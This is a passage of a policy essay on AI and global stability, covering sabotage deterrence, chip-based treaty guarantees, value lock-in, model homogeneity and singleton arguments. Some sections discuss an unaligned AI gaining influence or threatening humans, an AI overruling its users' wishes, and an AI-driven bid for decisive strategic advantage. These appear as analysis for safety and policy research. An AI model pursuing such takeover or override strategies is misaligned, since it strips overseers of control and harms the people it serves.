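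But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the collection, thinks a preventive attack is the path to war most closely tied to the AI race, and that it could happen even if the feared weapon is impossible. He also thinks China might well not want to attack. It could be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work and making better use of the results. A government with that plan would try to steal the companies' research and would have little reason to bomb their laboratories.

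The contributors disagree about whether faster progress would make war more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is, so she argues that quick and fairly open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the rush, because it makes companies and governments careless. Under Powell's model, Kreps's view has a further problem, because although a short race leaves less time in which to make mistakes, the same shift in power happens in fewer, larger steps.

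### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Since each state knows this, none should make the attempt.

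An important weakness of the analogy is that sabotage has to come before the dangerous system is finished, whereas a government retaliates against a nuclear attack after an explosion that is hard to mistake for anything else. Governments must therefore agree on what a dangerous project looks like, or at least guess each other's limits correctly. From outside, a training run for a better coding assistant may look much the same as one for a better cyberweapon.

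Mueller points out several problems with deterring the saboteurs themselves. A state that expects to remain anonymous has little fear of retaliation, though attacks small enough to hide may not do much damage. Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI industry may not work either, because a state that is losing the AI race might accept the loss of its data centres in exchange for destroying the leader's better ones. Threats of much harsher retaliation are less credible.

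It is also unclear how often the threat would keep anyone from acting. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. It begins with a one-off *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by being hostile whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither were hostile. With made-up payoffs, each country might get 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country therefore prefers sabotage, and both end up with 1 instead of 3.

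Root's model also ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. In MAIM, sabotage is supposed to remain a threat, but in Root's model the players carry it out. The incentives get worse when he adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes and repeated play. Repetition often helps players cooperate because they can punish each other in later rounds, but it may not help here because, as in Fearon's gunslinger example, a player who loses badly enough has no later round in which to retaliate.

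Root is more hopeful when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems to others. The two countries could then have a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation, and both would probably favor restricting open weights, whatever their other disagreements.

### Chips that hold a government to its promise

Preventive war happens in Powell's model because the rising power cannot commit to what it will offer later. In the worked example, it can credibly offer half of the benefits in each later period, but preventing the war would take only about 56 per cent. Both sides would gain a great deal from a way to hold the rising power to the larger offer.

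In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest building such devices into AI chips. A security processor in a tamper-resistant case would check what the chip was doing. It could prove to other countries that the chip was following agreed rules, or block any computation that broke them. If changes to the rules needed cryptographic signatures from other members of the agreement, a government could not simply drop the rules when it became stronger.

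States could use these chips to guarantee a balance of power in several ways. They could limit the size of training runs, but algorithms would keep improving, and a country with more chips could still run more AI researchers to improve them. Limiting what models can do would address the problem more directly, but would require capability tests that nobody could cheat. States could also cap their total computing power, limit their armed forces, or move all frontier development into a joint project.

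Another option is to let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing by withholding a licence that the chips need to operate. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to do this regularly, but the ability to do it would give the bloc that is behind leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They describe the result as a less explosive version of MAIM.

Sharing may be the most interesting option for the debate about openness. A leader could put a model on another country's controlled chips. That country could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back, but the recipient could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The recipient would get much of the independence that open weights provide, without the model becoming available to everyone else.

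Leading states would prefer to give a narrower *sovereignty guarantee*, a promise not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or deploy powerful new offensive weapons, because they could then keep most of the benefits of their lead. But the same commitment problem arises here, because a lagging state may be too weak to renegotiate by the time somebody invents a weapon that the agreement did not foresee. It may therefore insist on a balance of power while it still has some leverage.

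All of this requires rival governments to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own security processor and that the chip would run only if both processors agreed. Inspectors would also take apart some finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of a thousand. A state that secretly found a flaw could become the only one not bound by the rules, which might cause the sudden shift in power that the system was meant to prevent. These guarantees are still proposals, and Aarne and Petrie call those that fix the balance of power "a big ask".

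### How open weights affect the motive to attack

Openness helps most clearly by making the laggard's expected decline smaller. In the worked example, a fall from 0.7 to 0.4 leads to war but a fall to 0.5 does not. Released models prevent the war if they let the laggard keep up well enough to fall only to 0.5. They also make it easier to be a fast follower, and a country that gets a useful new model from its rival every few months has something to lose by bombing the rival's data centres.

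The leader may expect the same release to weaken its own position. Mueller notes that a state that already has advanced AI might attack to preserve its advantage. If the leader expects a leak or a release to cut its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4, it is in the position of the older power in the example. It would usually lose much less by stopping its own companies from publishing than by starting a war, but restricting them would not stop foreign companies from publishing.

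Open release of models can also make shifts in power more sudden. A country that would have needed years to develop a capability may get it in an afternoon by downloading a model. The balance between two rivals may hardly move if both can use the model equally well, but it may shift quickly if only one has the data centres or drone factories to exploit it. This could happen between many pairs of states in the same month. Frequent, small improvements are safer in this respect than a long gap followed by a very capable model, even if states end up with the same capabilities either way.

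Publishing AI models can reduce the kind of misjudgement that helped cause the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Anyone can test a published model, so a rival learns at least what the developer could build some months earlier. The rival learns much less about what the developer has kept back. If a government suspects that the developer has a far better model in secret, a very good release may frighten it more than no release at all.

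Limits on AI are harder to verify once the weights of powerful models are public. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI is already poorly suited to arms control because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, and inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would probably also see military and commercial secrets. Inspectors can still look for the large data centres that frontier training needs, but their job is much harder if the dangerous step is fine-tuning a published model, which takes far fewer chips.

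Aarne and Petrie think that an attacker might need to compromise only one controlled device to extract a powerful model from their system. If the model's weights were open, the attacker would not need to compromise any. A treaty enforced through their controlled chips could still limit the training of future models, but a state could not reassure a rival by offering to give up a capability it had already published.

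## Stability as a lasting plurality of values

In 1750 the great powers of Europe disagreed about who should rule Silesia, but all of them allowed slavery or serfdom. Britain and France ran slave colonies, and lords in Russia, Prussia and Austria had serfs. If the powers' values had stopped changing that year, the balance between them would have preserved both practices, and a lasting peace might have preserved them even better.

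People who define stability as a plurality of values want many different aims and ways of life to keep real influence, and they want people to remain able to revise them. They don't consider a world stable just because its powers are independent and at peace. In 1750 hardly anyone in power wanted to abolish slavery. It ended largely because enslaved people rebelled, and because a movement that began with a few Quakers and other dissenters won over many voters and politicians. Slavery could have lasted much longer if nobody had been free to dissent or able to change their mind.

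A world with many governments can still have little variety in values. Thirteenth-century Europe had dozens of rulers, nearly all of them Catholic. When Pope Innocent III called a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, no great power shared their beliefs. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, according to William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

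### How values could stop changing

MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, cares much more about which values last than about which rulers do. He worries most about *lock-in*, as defined in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) By that definition, global values become locked in at a particular time if, before then, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to leave it.

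By this definition, several values can be locked in together. Values can also be locked in when the powerful are able to change their minds but almost certainly won't. Lock-in comes in degrees, since nobody can say exactly how much smaller the set has to be.

Values have kept changing partly because people die and their children never copy them exactly, and partly because judges reinterpret constitutions, inventions upset the social order, and foreigners invade. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A government could train an AI to enforce its constitution and store copies of the AI in many places. As the working versions learned new things and perhaps drifted, the government could load the original and ask it whether they still followed the constitution. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

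Storing the goals exactly is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance a year of getting any given binary digit wrong. A single copy will probably have that digit wrong within seventy years. If the institution keeps eleven copies and corrects them once a year by majority vote, the chance that most of them have the digit wrong in any given year is about one in two billion. Ten more copies make that chance over ten million times smaller. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years.

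Rulers could also shape what future generations value. Most new minds may be AI systems, with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely approved of him, and would not need to spy on anyone. The same technology could stop moral change in a democracy if each generation made sure the next one agreed with it.

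The economist Robin Hanson doubts most of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. Software can also last forever, but programmers have to keep changing it or it stops working well. Hanson also doubts that anyone could separate an AI's values from the rest of its mind and keep them fixed while it learned.

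Firms and cities are weak comparisons because no firm can bring back its founder, unchanged, to check on the current managers. Hanson's doubt that values can be separated from knowledge is more serious. An AI from 2040 may not understand a question about the world of 2400, and once taught enough to understand, it is no longer quite the original. MacAskill's scheme needs a way to tell learning from drift, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

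However, the rulers wouldn't need the whole scheme at the start. MacAskill describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten such stages would last 10,230 years. If the rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, they have only a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance is about 81 per cent, and adding more stages hardly lowers it. So the rulers must quickly reduce their risk of losing power, as well as plan further ahead.

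None of this requires a world ruler. If defending territory becomes far easier than taking it, and stays that way, many powers could keep what they have forever. MacAskill's example is the settlement of space, where whoever first occupied a star system might be impossible to dislodge. A hundred groups could then each hold a share of the universe for as long as it lasted. This would fully achieve stability in the sense of survival of powers, but a movement that began after the division would have no territory, and each group could by then have fixed its own members' values.

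### How much variety, and how much permanence

*The value of moral diversity*, another Forethought essay, estimates that between about ten thousand and a million people should share power if the aim is to reach one of the best possible futures. The estimate assumes that these people differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do.

Suppose one person in a thousand holds some valuable moral view. If ten people picked at random run the world, there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them holds it. With a hundred people the chance is about 10 per cent, with a thousand it is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand it is nearly certain. A world of five great powers, each run by one unaccountable leader, does very badly by this standard. A world with only one power does much better if that power is a democracy with fifty million equal voters.

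Even one person with a rare view can make a large difference. In a simple model from *The value of moral diversity*, most powerful people are "easygoers", who bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap. A few people with better values and a few rivals with incompatible values divide the distant galaxies between them. If there were one of each, equally rich, each would get half of the distant galaxies, however small their share of the world's wealth.

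Trade between groups with different values is a large part of the case for plurality. One group may care mostly about wilderness on Earth and another about creating happy lives far away, and both do better if each gives up what it wants less. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a mixture of partial moral agreement and trade the most likely route to a very good future. But differences in values also bring conflict. As they explain in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, people with different values can threaten to bring about whatever the others hate most, and some may carry out the threat. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, the way most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs.

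MacAskill would rather keep the question of values open. He wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded and exploratory values, but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether (the passage is discussed in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). His later essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which a society can find its way to an excellent future without knowing beforehand what that future is. In a viatopia, many options would remain possible, people would be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments would tend to win.

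The essay also argues that these arrangements should be hard for anyone to overturn. A society must lock in some institutions to avoid locking in its values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox." Free speech is the obvious candidate. But someone has to decide what counts as free speech, and a sect that considers blasphemy the worst crime will not see a permanent right to blaspheme as neutral.

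### Whether each group can keep its share

In noughts and crosses, the second player has no strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it as if playing second. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies a similar idea to the long-run future.

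An unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from people's, will have some best strategy for shaping the future. Christiano assumes that an equally large group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much *flexible influence*, meaning things such as money, computers and allies, which are useful for almost any aim. The humans can gain this influence first and decide later what they want the future to look like.

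Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The humans can divide into 99 groups with 1 per cent each, and every group can copy the AI's strategy. Each of the hundred equal players can then expect 1 per cent of the final resources, so the humans together can expect 99 per cent. They could probably do better by working together to shut the AI down.

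If the argument works, it also applies between human groups. A religious community with 2 per cent of the world's resources could expect to keep about 2 per cent, even without a central authority to protect it. But it would need AI about as good as everyone else's. Otherwise it might see what other groups were doing but be unable to copy it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, within countries as well as between them. Open weights are one way to provide this access, but only for the models that developers choose to publish.

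Plurality can be lost even if every group's expected share of the world stays the same. Suppose a hundred groups each start with 1 per cent, and the best strategy is a gamble that either wins everything or loses everything. If they all take it, each has a 1 per cent chance of owning the world, so its expected share is still 1 per cent, but 99 of the hundred sets of values will disappear. Groups that would rather have a certain 1 per cent can agree not to gamble, if they can enforce the agreement.

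Christiano also lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that aligning AI may be too hard. If only AI systems with their own goals can carry out the best strategies, people will have no aligned AI with which to copy those strategies. Even with aligned AI, people grow old and hand over control to children with different values, while an AI can keep its goals. People also need air and food, so an AI could threaten them with an engineered disease that would not harm the AI.

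Persuasion may also be one-sided. People risk losing their values if they listen to a very clever opponent, but if they refuse to listen, they can no longer learn from anyone. An AI that cares only about winning may take risks that nobody else would, and its copies can work together more easily than 99 human groups with old quarrels. Threats to cause suffering also work only against those who care about it.

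Several of these advantages would also help a fanatical human group against a tolerant one. Fanatics may care less about the deaths their plans cause, and they try to make sure their children agree with them. The values that supporters of plurality most want to keep, such as openness to argument, could therefore be among the first to decline.

Wei Dai, who replied to Christiano at length under the essay, thinks there is a deeper difficulty. Christiano wants AI to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that people can correct it and that it respects their present wishes. Dai objects that people make many kinds of mistakes about their own long-term interests. Suppose a family asks its AI to spend their savings on a larger house, while an unaligned AI invests in chip factories. The family will lose influence if its AI does as they ask, but an AI that overrules them is no longer corrigible in any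 ordinary sense.

Christiano answers that he means much broader wishes, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He says the AI should act on what people would prefer after thinking about it, and nearly everyone would prefer to stay in control of their resources. Dai suspects that Christiano means narrow requests when he argues that the system is safe and broad ones when he argues that it can compete. Christiano replies that the narrow requests belong to one step of training, and that the finished system learns from an even smarter AI, whose knowledge of useful resources matches that of any unaligned AI.

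This answers the objection about competitiveness better than the one about control. As another commenter pointed out, people would disagree with their present selves about many things after long reflection, so an AI that follows the wishes they would have then may often displease them now. A traditional community could keep its full share of the world's resources this way and still find its AI acting on what its members would believe after giving up the tradition.

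Christiano partly agrees with Dai about another danger. People who care less about the distant future will spend more now, while an AI that cares only about the distant future will save. In his essay, Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage for the AI, but Dai points out that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano adds that some people may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

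### Competition and what it rewards

In *The future of human evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers possible futures in which free competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Music, play and friendship take time and energy, which a competitor that does without them can use to grow.

Small differences in growth rates add up. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year, and the other spends a little on things it enjoys and grows by 4 per cent. After a century the second group has 28 per cent of the total, and after five centuries it has less than 1 per cent. Nobody has attacked it, and it is richer than ever, but it no longer has much influence.

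In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the winners are not conscious. People who exist as software hire specialised programs to do parts of their thinking, because the programs are cheaper and better. They replace one part after another until the economy runs efficiently but nobody is left to benefit from it.

The second group could keep its half by strategy-stealing. It would copy the first group, reinvest everything for five hundred years, and enjoy its resources only afterwards. This works if the competition eventually ends, for instance because each side's territory becomes impossible to conquer. If the competition never ends, the group can never safely start spending, and it may eventually forget what it meant to spend its resources on.

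Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a nearer version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies begin to use AI for management, and those that automate more take business from those that automate less. In time, the automated companies mostly make materials and machines for each other. They become so fast and complicated that regulators can't follow what they are doing. They also make many people rich for a while, so few want to stop them. Eventually the companies use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air.

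In Critch's story, this outcome can happen without any company wanting it. A manager who refused to automate would lose customers to one who did, so the work would soon be automated anyway. He argues that researchers who look only for bad intentions inside a single AI system will miss the danger. His story assumes that the human owners never jointly tell their companies to stop. They would have good reason to do so if their AI systems were loyal and clear about where things were going, so the scenario requires either a failure to align those systems or owners who cannot agree on a limit.

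Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what competition rewards. Such a policy might tax growth and use the money to support ways of life that would otherwise decline. It would require something close to what he calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

Hanson agrees that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster if central powers regulate the competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. MacAskill has proposed international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from taking over a market. Hanson complains that MacAskill ignores the danger from whoever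 would enforce these rules.

History supports Hanson's claim about speed. The Cathars lasted less than a century and a half after the crusade began, whereas Europe's states have competed for much longer without settling on one language or creed. But the competitors were all human and had to leave time for sleep and children. Competition among people could not eliminate those needs, so the survival of those needs so far is weak evidence about a competition in which some competitors don't have them.

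### Many ways of life under one authority

A central power can also be used to protect variety, as Robert Nozick described in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed famous people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor, and asked whether any one kind of society could be best for all of them. He thought plainly not, and proposed a *framework for utopia* in which people could try out many kinds of society.

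In Nozick's framework, anyone may start a community, join one that will accept them, or leave. A community can be communist, monastic or devoted to getting rich, and it can impose much stricter rules on its members than Nozick would allow a state to impose on its citizens. It may try to convert its neighbours but not force them. Bad communities should lose members and good ones attract imitators, so the arrangement can improve without anyone designing the ideal society first.

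Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from conquering each other, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. Leaving also has to be a real option. A child who has never heard of any other way of life can't meaningfully choose to stay, and Nozick thought communities would have to tell their children about the alternatives.

Some groups already live in something like this. The Amish in the United States are pacifists with no army or foreign protector, and they do without much modern technology. Their population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 now, mostly because they have large families and most of the children stay. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The decision illustrates Nozick's difficulty with children, since less schooling probably makes it harder for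 them to leave.

MacAskill has suggested testing almost any social idea, including Marxist and anarchist ones, in charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws, to find out which works best. Quillette's *The problem with longtermism* (2022) objects that a real city is not a blank slate for social engineers. This is a good objection to planners who would assign people to experiments, but it has less force against Nozick, whose communities begin with people who want to live in them. Even so, few people can afford to move whenever they change their minds.

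A more basic problem is that the central authority may stop protecting the communities. Henry IV of France guaranteed Protestants the right to worship in 1598, and his grandson Louis XIV took it away 87 years later. The Ottoman Empire's Christian communities likewise depended on a government they could not resist. Nozick wrote that he had nothing special to add to the usual ideas about controlling a central authority, such as federations and checks and balances. His framework therefore describes what the authority should do but doesn't explain why it would keep doing it.

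Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* argues that people who value cultural variety should pay much more attention to the institutions and practices that prevent empire and keep different cultures going. Value pluralism needs such practices, though it doesn't require permanent war between states. The post criticises MacAskill for treating technology as what decides whether values lock in, when the same technology can often serve competing values equally well. The small country of Switzerland, for example, has kept four national languages with local control of schools and no special technology.

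### Whether many models means many values

If people increasingly write, learn and make decisions with the help of AI, the variety of values will depend partly on whether the models differ. A thousand communities could each run a private copy of the same model that nobody can switch off and still get much the same advice.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, tested how much language models' answers vary when a question has no single right answer. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They had each model answer 100 of these requests, 50 times per request, with settings that allow for randomness, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

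For 79 per cent of the requests, the average similarity between a single model's answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with pairs averaging about 0.71 to 0.82, even when the models came from different companies. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors fell into two groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller to a weaver.

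Producing the same metaphor doesn't show that models share the same values. The test also measured default responses, and a user who wants a more unusual metaphor can get one by asking. But most people probably take the first answer, so the defaults matter. The similarity between different companies' models is the most worrying result for supporters of plurality, because adding another supplier may add very little variety.

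One reason for the similarity may be that models learn from much the same internet text, and sometimes from each other's answers. Another is that different models are built from the same earlier ones. In *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk examined about 348,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. More than 70 per cent had never been downloaded, and 1 per cent accounted for 99 per cent of downloads.

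Most of the models that people adapt also come from a few families. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief, reports that 63 per cent of the new fine-tuned and derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 descended from Chinese models, with Alibaba's Qwen family the most popular. But the leading families change. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from 2020 to 2025 and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share to Chinese companies, community groups and unaffiliated developers.

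Adaptation doesn't necessarily increase variety either. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced the family trees of 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They found that two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, so people were often changing the parent in the same direction. One common change was to drop support for languages other than English.

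Models' political leanings are also similar, but fairly easy to change. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, both open and closed, and most came out left of centre. He then fine-tuned models on modest amounts of left-wing or right-wing writing, and their results moved as he intended. Multiple-choice tests are a crude measure, since a model may answer quite differently when helping with an essay. The results still suggest that the common slant comes from choices made late in training, and that others who have the weights can reverse it with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

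Censorship can be harder to remove. The American company Perplexity retrained R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions that the Chinese government discourages. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics and used some 40,000 prompts in several languages. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of the retrained model with a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The program had found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts on a model whose training data was public.

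The retrained model did well at full precision, but some of the refusals came back when the researchers compressed it, storing its parameters less precisely so that it could run on cheaper machines. Communities without much hardware are the most likely to use compressed models. The smaller DeepSeek model the researchers tested also showed signs of censorship, although DeepSeek had built it by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A developer's restrictions can therefore spread to a model that originated with a company in another country.

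People have successfully changed open models to suit themselves. Kazuki Fujii and colleagues made Swallow (2024) by adding Japanese characters to Llama 2's vocabulary and training it further on Japanese web pages. Its Japanese kept improving as the extra training continued up to 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Meta had used for the original, and it outperformed models trained from scratch in Japanese and English. A university or a medium-sized company can afford this much training, but a village can't.

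A model can be fluent in Japanese without having Japanese values. In *AceGPT* (2024), Huang Huang and colleagues tried to change both a model's language and its values. They trained Llama 2 further on Arabic text, fine-tuned it on questions from Arabic speakers, and then rewarded it for answers that fitted local culture. It outperformed other open Arabic models on their test of cultural knowledge and values. But they used GPT-4, an American company's model, to write many of the answers the Arabic model learned from and to judge which answers were better. This was much cheaper than asking thousands of Arabic speakers, but the model therefore learned local values partly from GPT-4's portrayal of them.

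## The case that only a common authority can be stable

Each kind of stability described so far assumes that a world with many capable actors can last. Some people think such a world is temporary. They expect that one actor will get far enough ahead to rule the rest, or that somebody will eventually use a new technology to ruin everyone unless a common authority stops them. They therefore care less about keeping many powers in balance than about which authority comes next and whether it comes in time.

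The idea is much older than AI. Kings, popes and poets have imagined a politically united world since ancient times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), and some supporters have seen it as the definitive cure for war. The idea also has academic defenders. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) quotes Alexander Wendt, a leading American theorist of international relations, as calling a world government "inevitable".

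### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and must control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It might not even have a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers must favour one another. Once enough people follow it, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and the whole world may end up acting on it.

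A treaty regime could also count as a singleton if it could make every state comply and stop any from leaving. Existing treaties fall well short of this. Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United Nations isn't a singleton either, because five of its members can veto any action against themselves.

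Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain people with very different aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it.

### Why one actor might end up on top

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and now international organisations. The trend has not been steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. Rome and the Mauryas, whose conquests Kaufman and colleagues describe, came to dominate their regions but later lost control of them. Bostrom answers that surveillance and other security technologies might let a future singleton prevent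 every internal challenge and so last forever.

AI could provide a much quicker route. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which it attributes to some AI experts and company leaders. In this doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses them to design new weapons and defences until it can disable its rivals' forces, including their nuclear weapons, with little loss to itself. It then has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world, and can shut down every other AI programme by threat or force.

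Each step is open to doubt. Fearon's argument about submarines and hidden warheads casts doubt on the disarming strike. As Amadori and colleagues point out, the doctrine also assumes that the leader can control its own AI, and a state that won the race might still fall apart internally. The doctrine is a prediction, so someone can accept it while dreading the result. Bostrom's later work, by contrast, gives a reason to want a common authority.

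### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, or confiscated all the world's glass. Many cities would have been destroyed by people who wanted revenge or money, or who were curious. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom considers this luck, because nobody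 knew that a bomb would be hard to make before doing the physics.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question,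 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The remedy depends on the invention. If anyone could make a weapon, states would need to watch people closely enough to stop them in the act. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. But policing citizens would not stop states from using a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. That would require an authority able to forbid the weapon and inspect every state. Some inventions would require both remedies. A man-made pandemic, for example, could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

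Bostrom thinks it is risky to wait until such a danger is obvious before building an authority, because negotiations take decades and there might be only days of warning. In 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

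### The arithmetic of many holders

If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Bostrom notes, without using this formula, that when many actors can each do something on their own, the probability that somebody does it approaches one as their number grows.

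| Holders | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A million holders are far more dangerous than ten states, even though each holder is a thousand times more trustworthy than each state. One in a million is not an especially pessimistic guess, since Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. But the ten states run the same risk in a century that the million holders run in a year, so limiting a technology to a few holders mostly delays the danger.

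The calculation depends heavily on the holders failing independently. If their failures have a common cause, catastrophes come in clusters, with more quiet years in between. In the extreme case that a million holders would all act on the same rare trigger and never otherwise, the yearly risk is one in a million instead of 63 per cent. Bostrom also expects that one attack would give many more people the idea. Such imitation doesn't affect the chance of a first attack, but it matters a great deal if civilisation can survive one attack and not three hundred.

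The formula also assumes that one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe. That may be true of an engineered disease, which spreads by itself, but a nuclear bomb destroys one city. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a crude bomb took a year's work by five semi-skilled people. If a pathogen able to kill billions were equally hard to make, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. The formula is also wrong for states, because governments start wars in response to each other, so much of the risk depends on how pairs of states interact.

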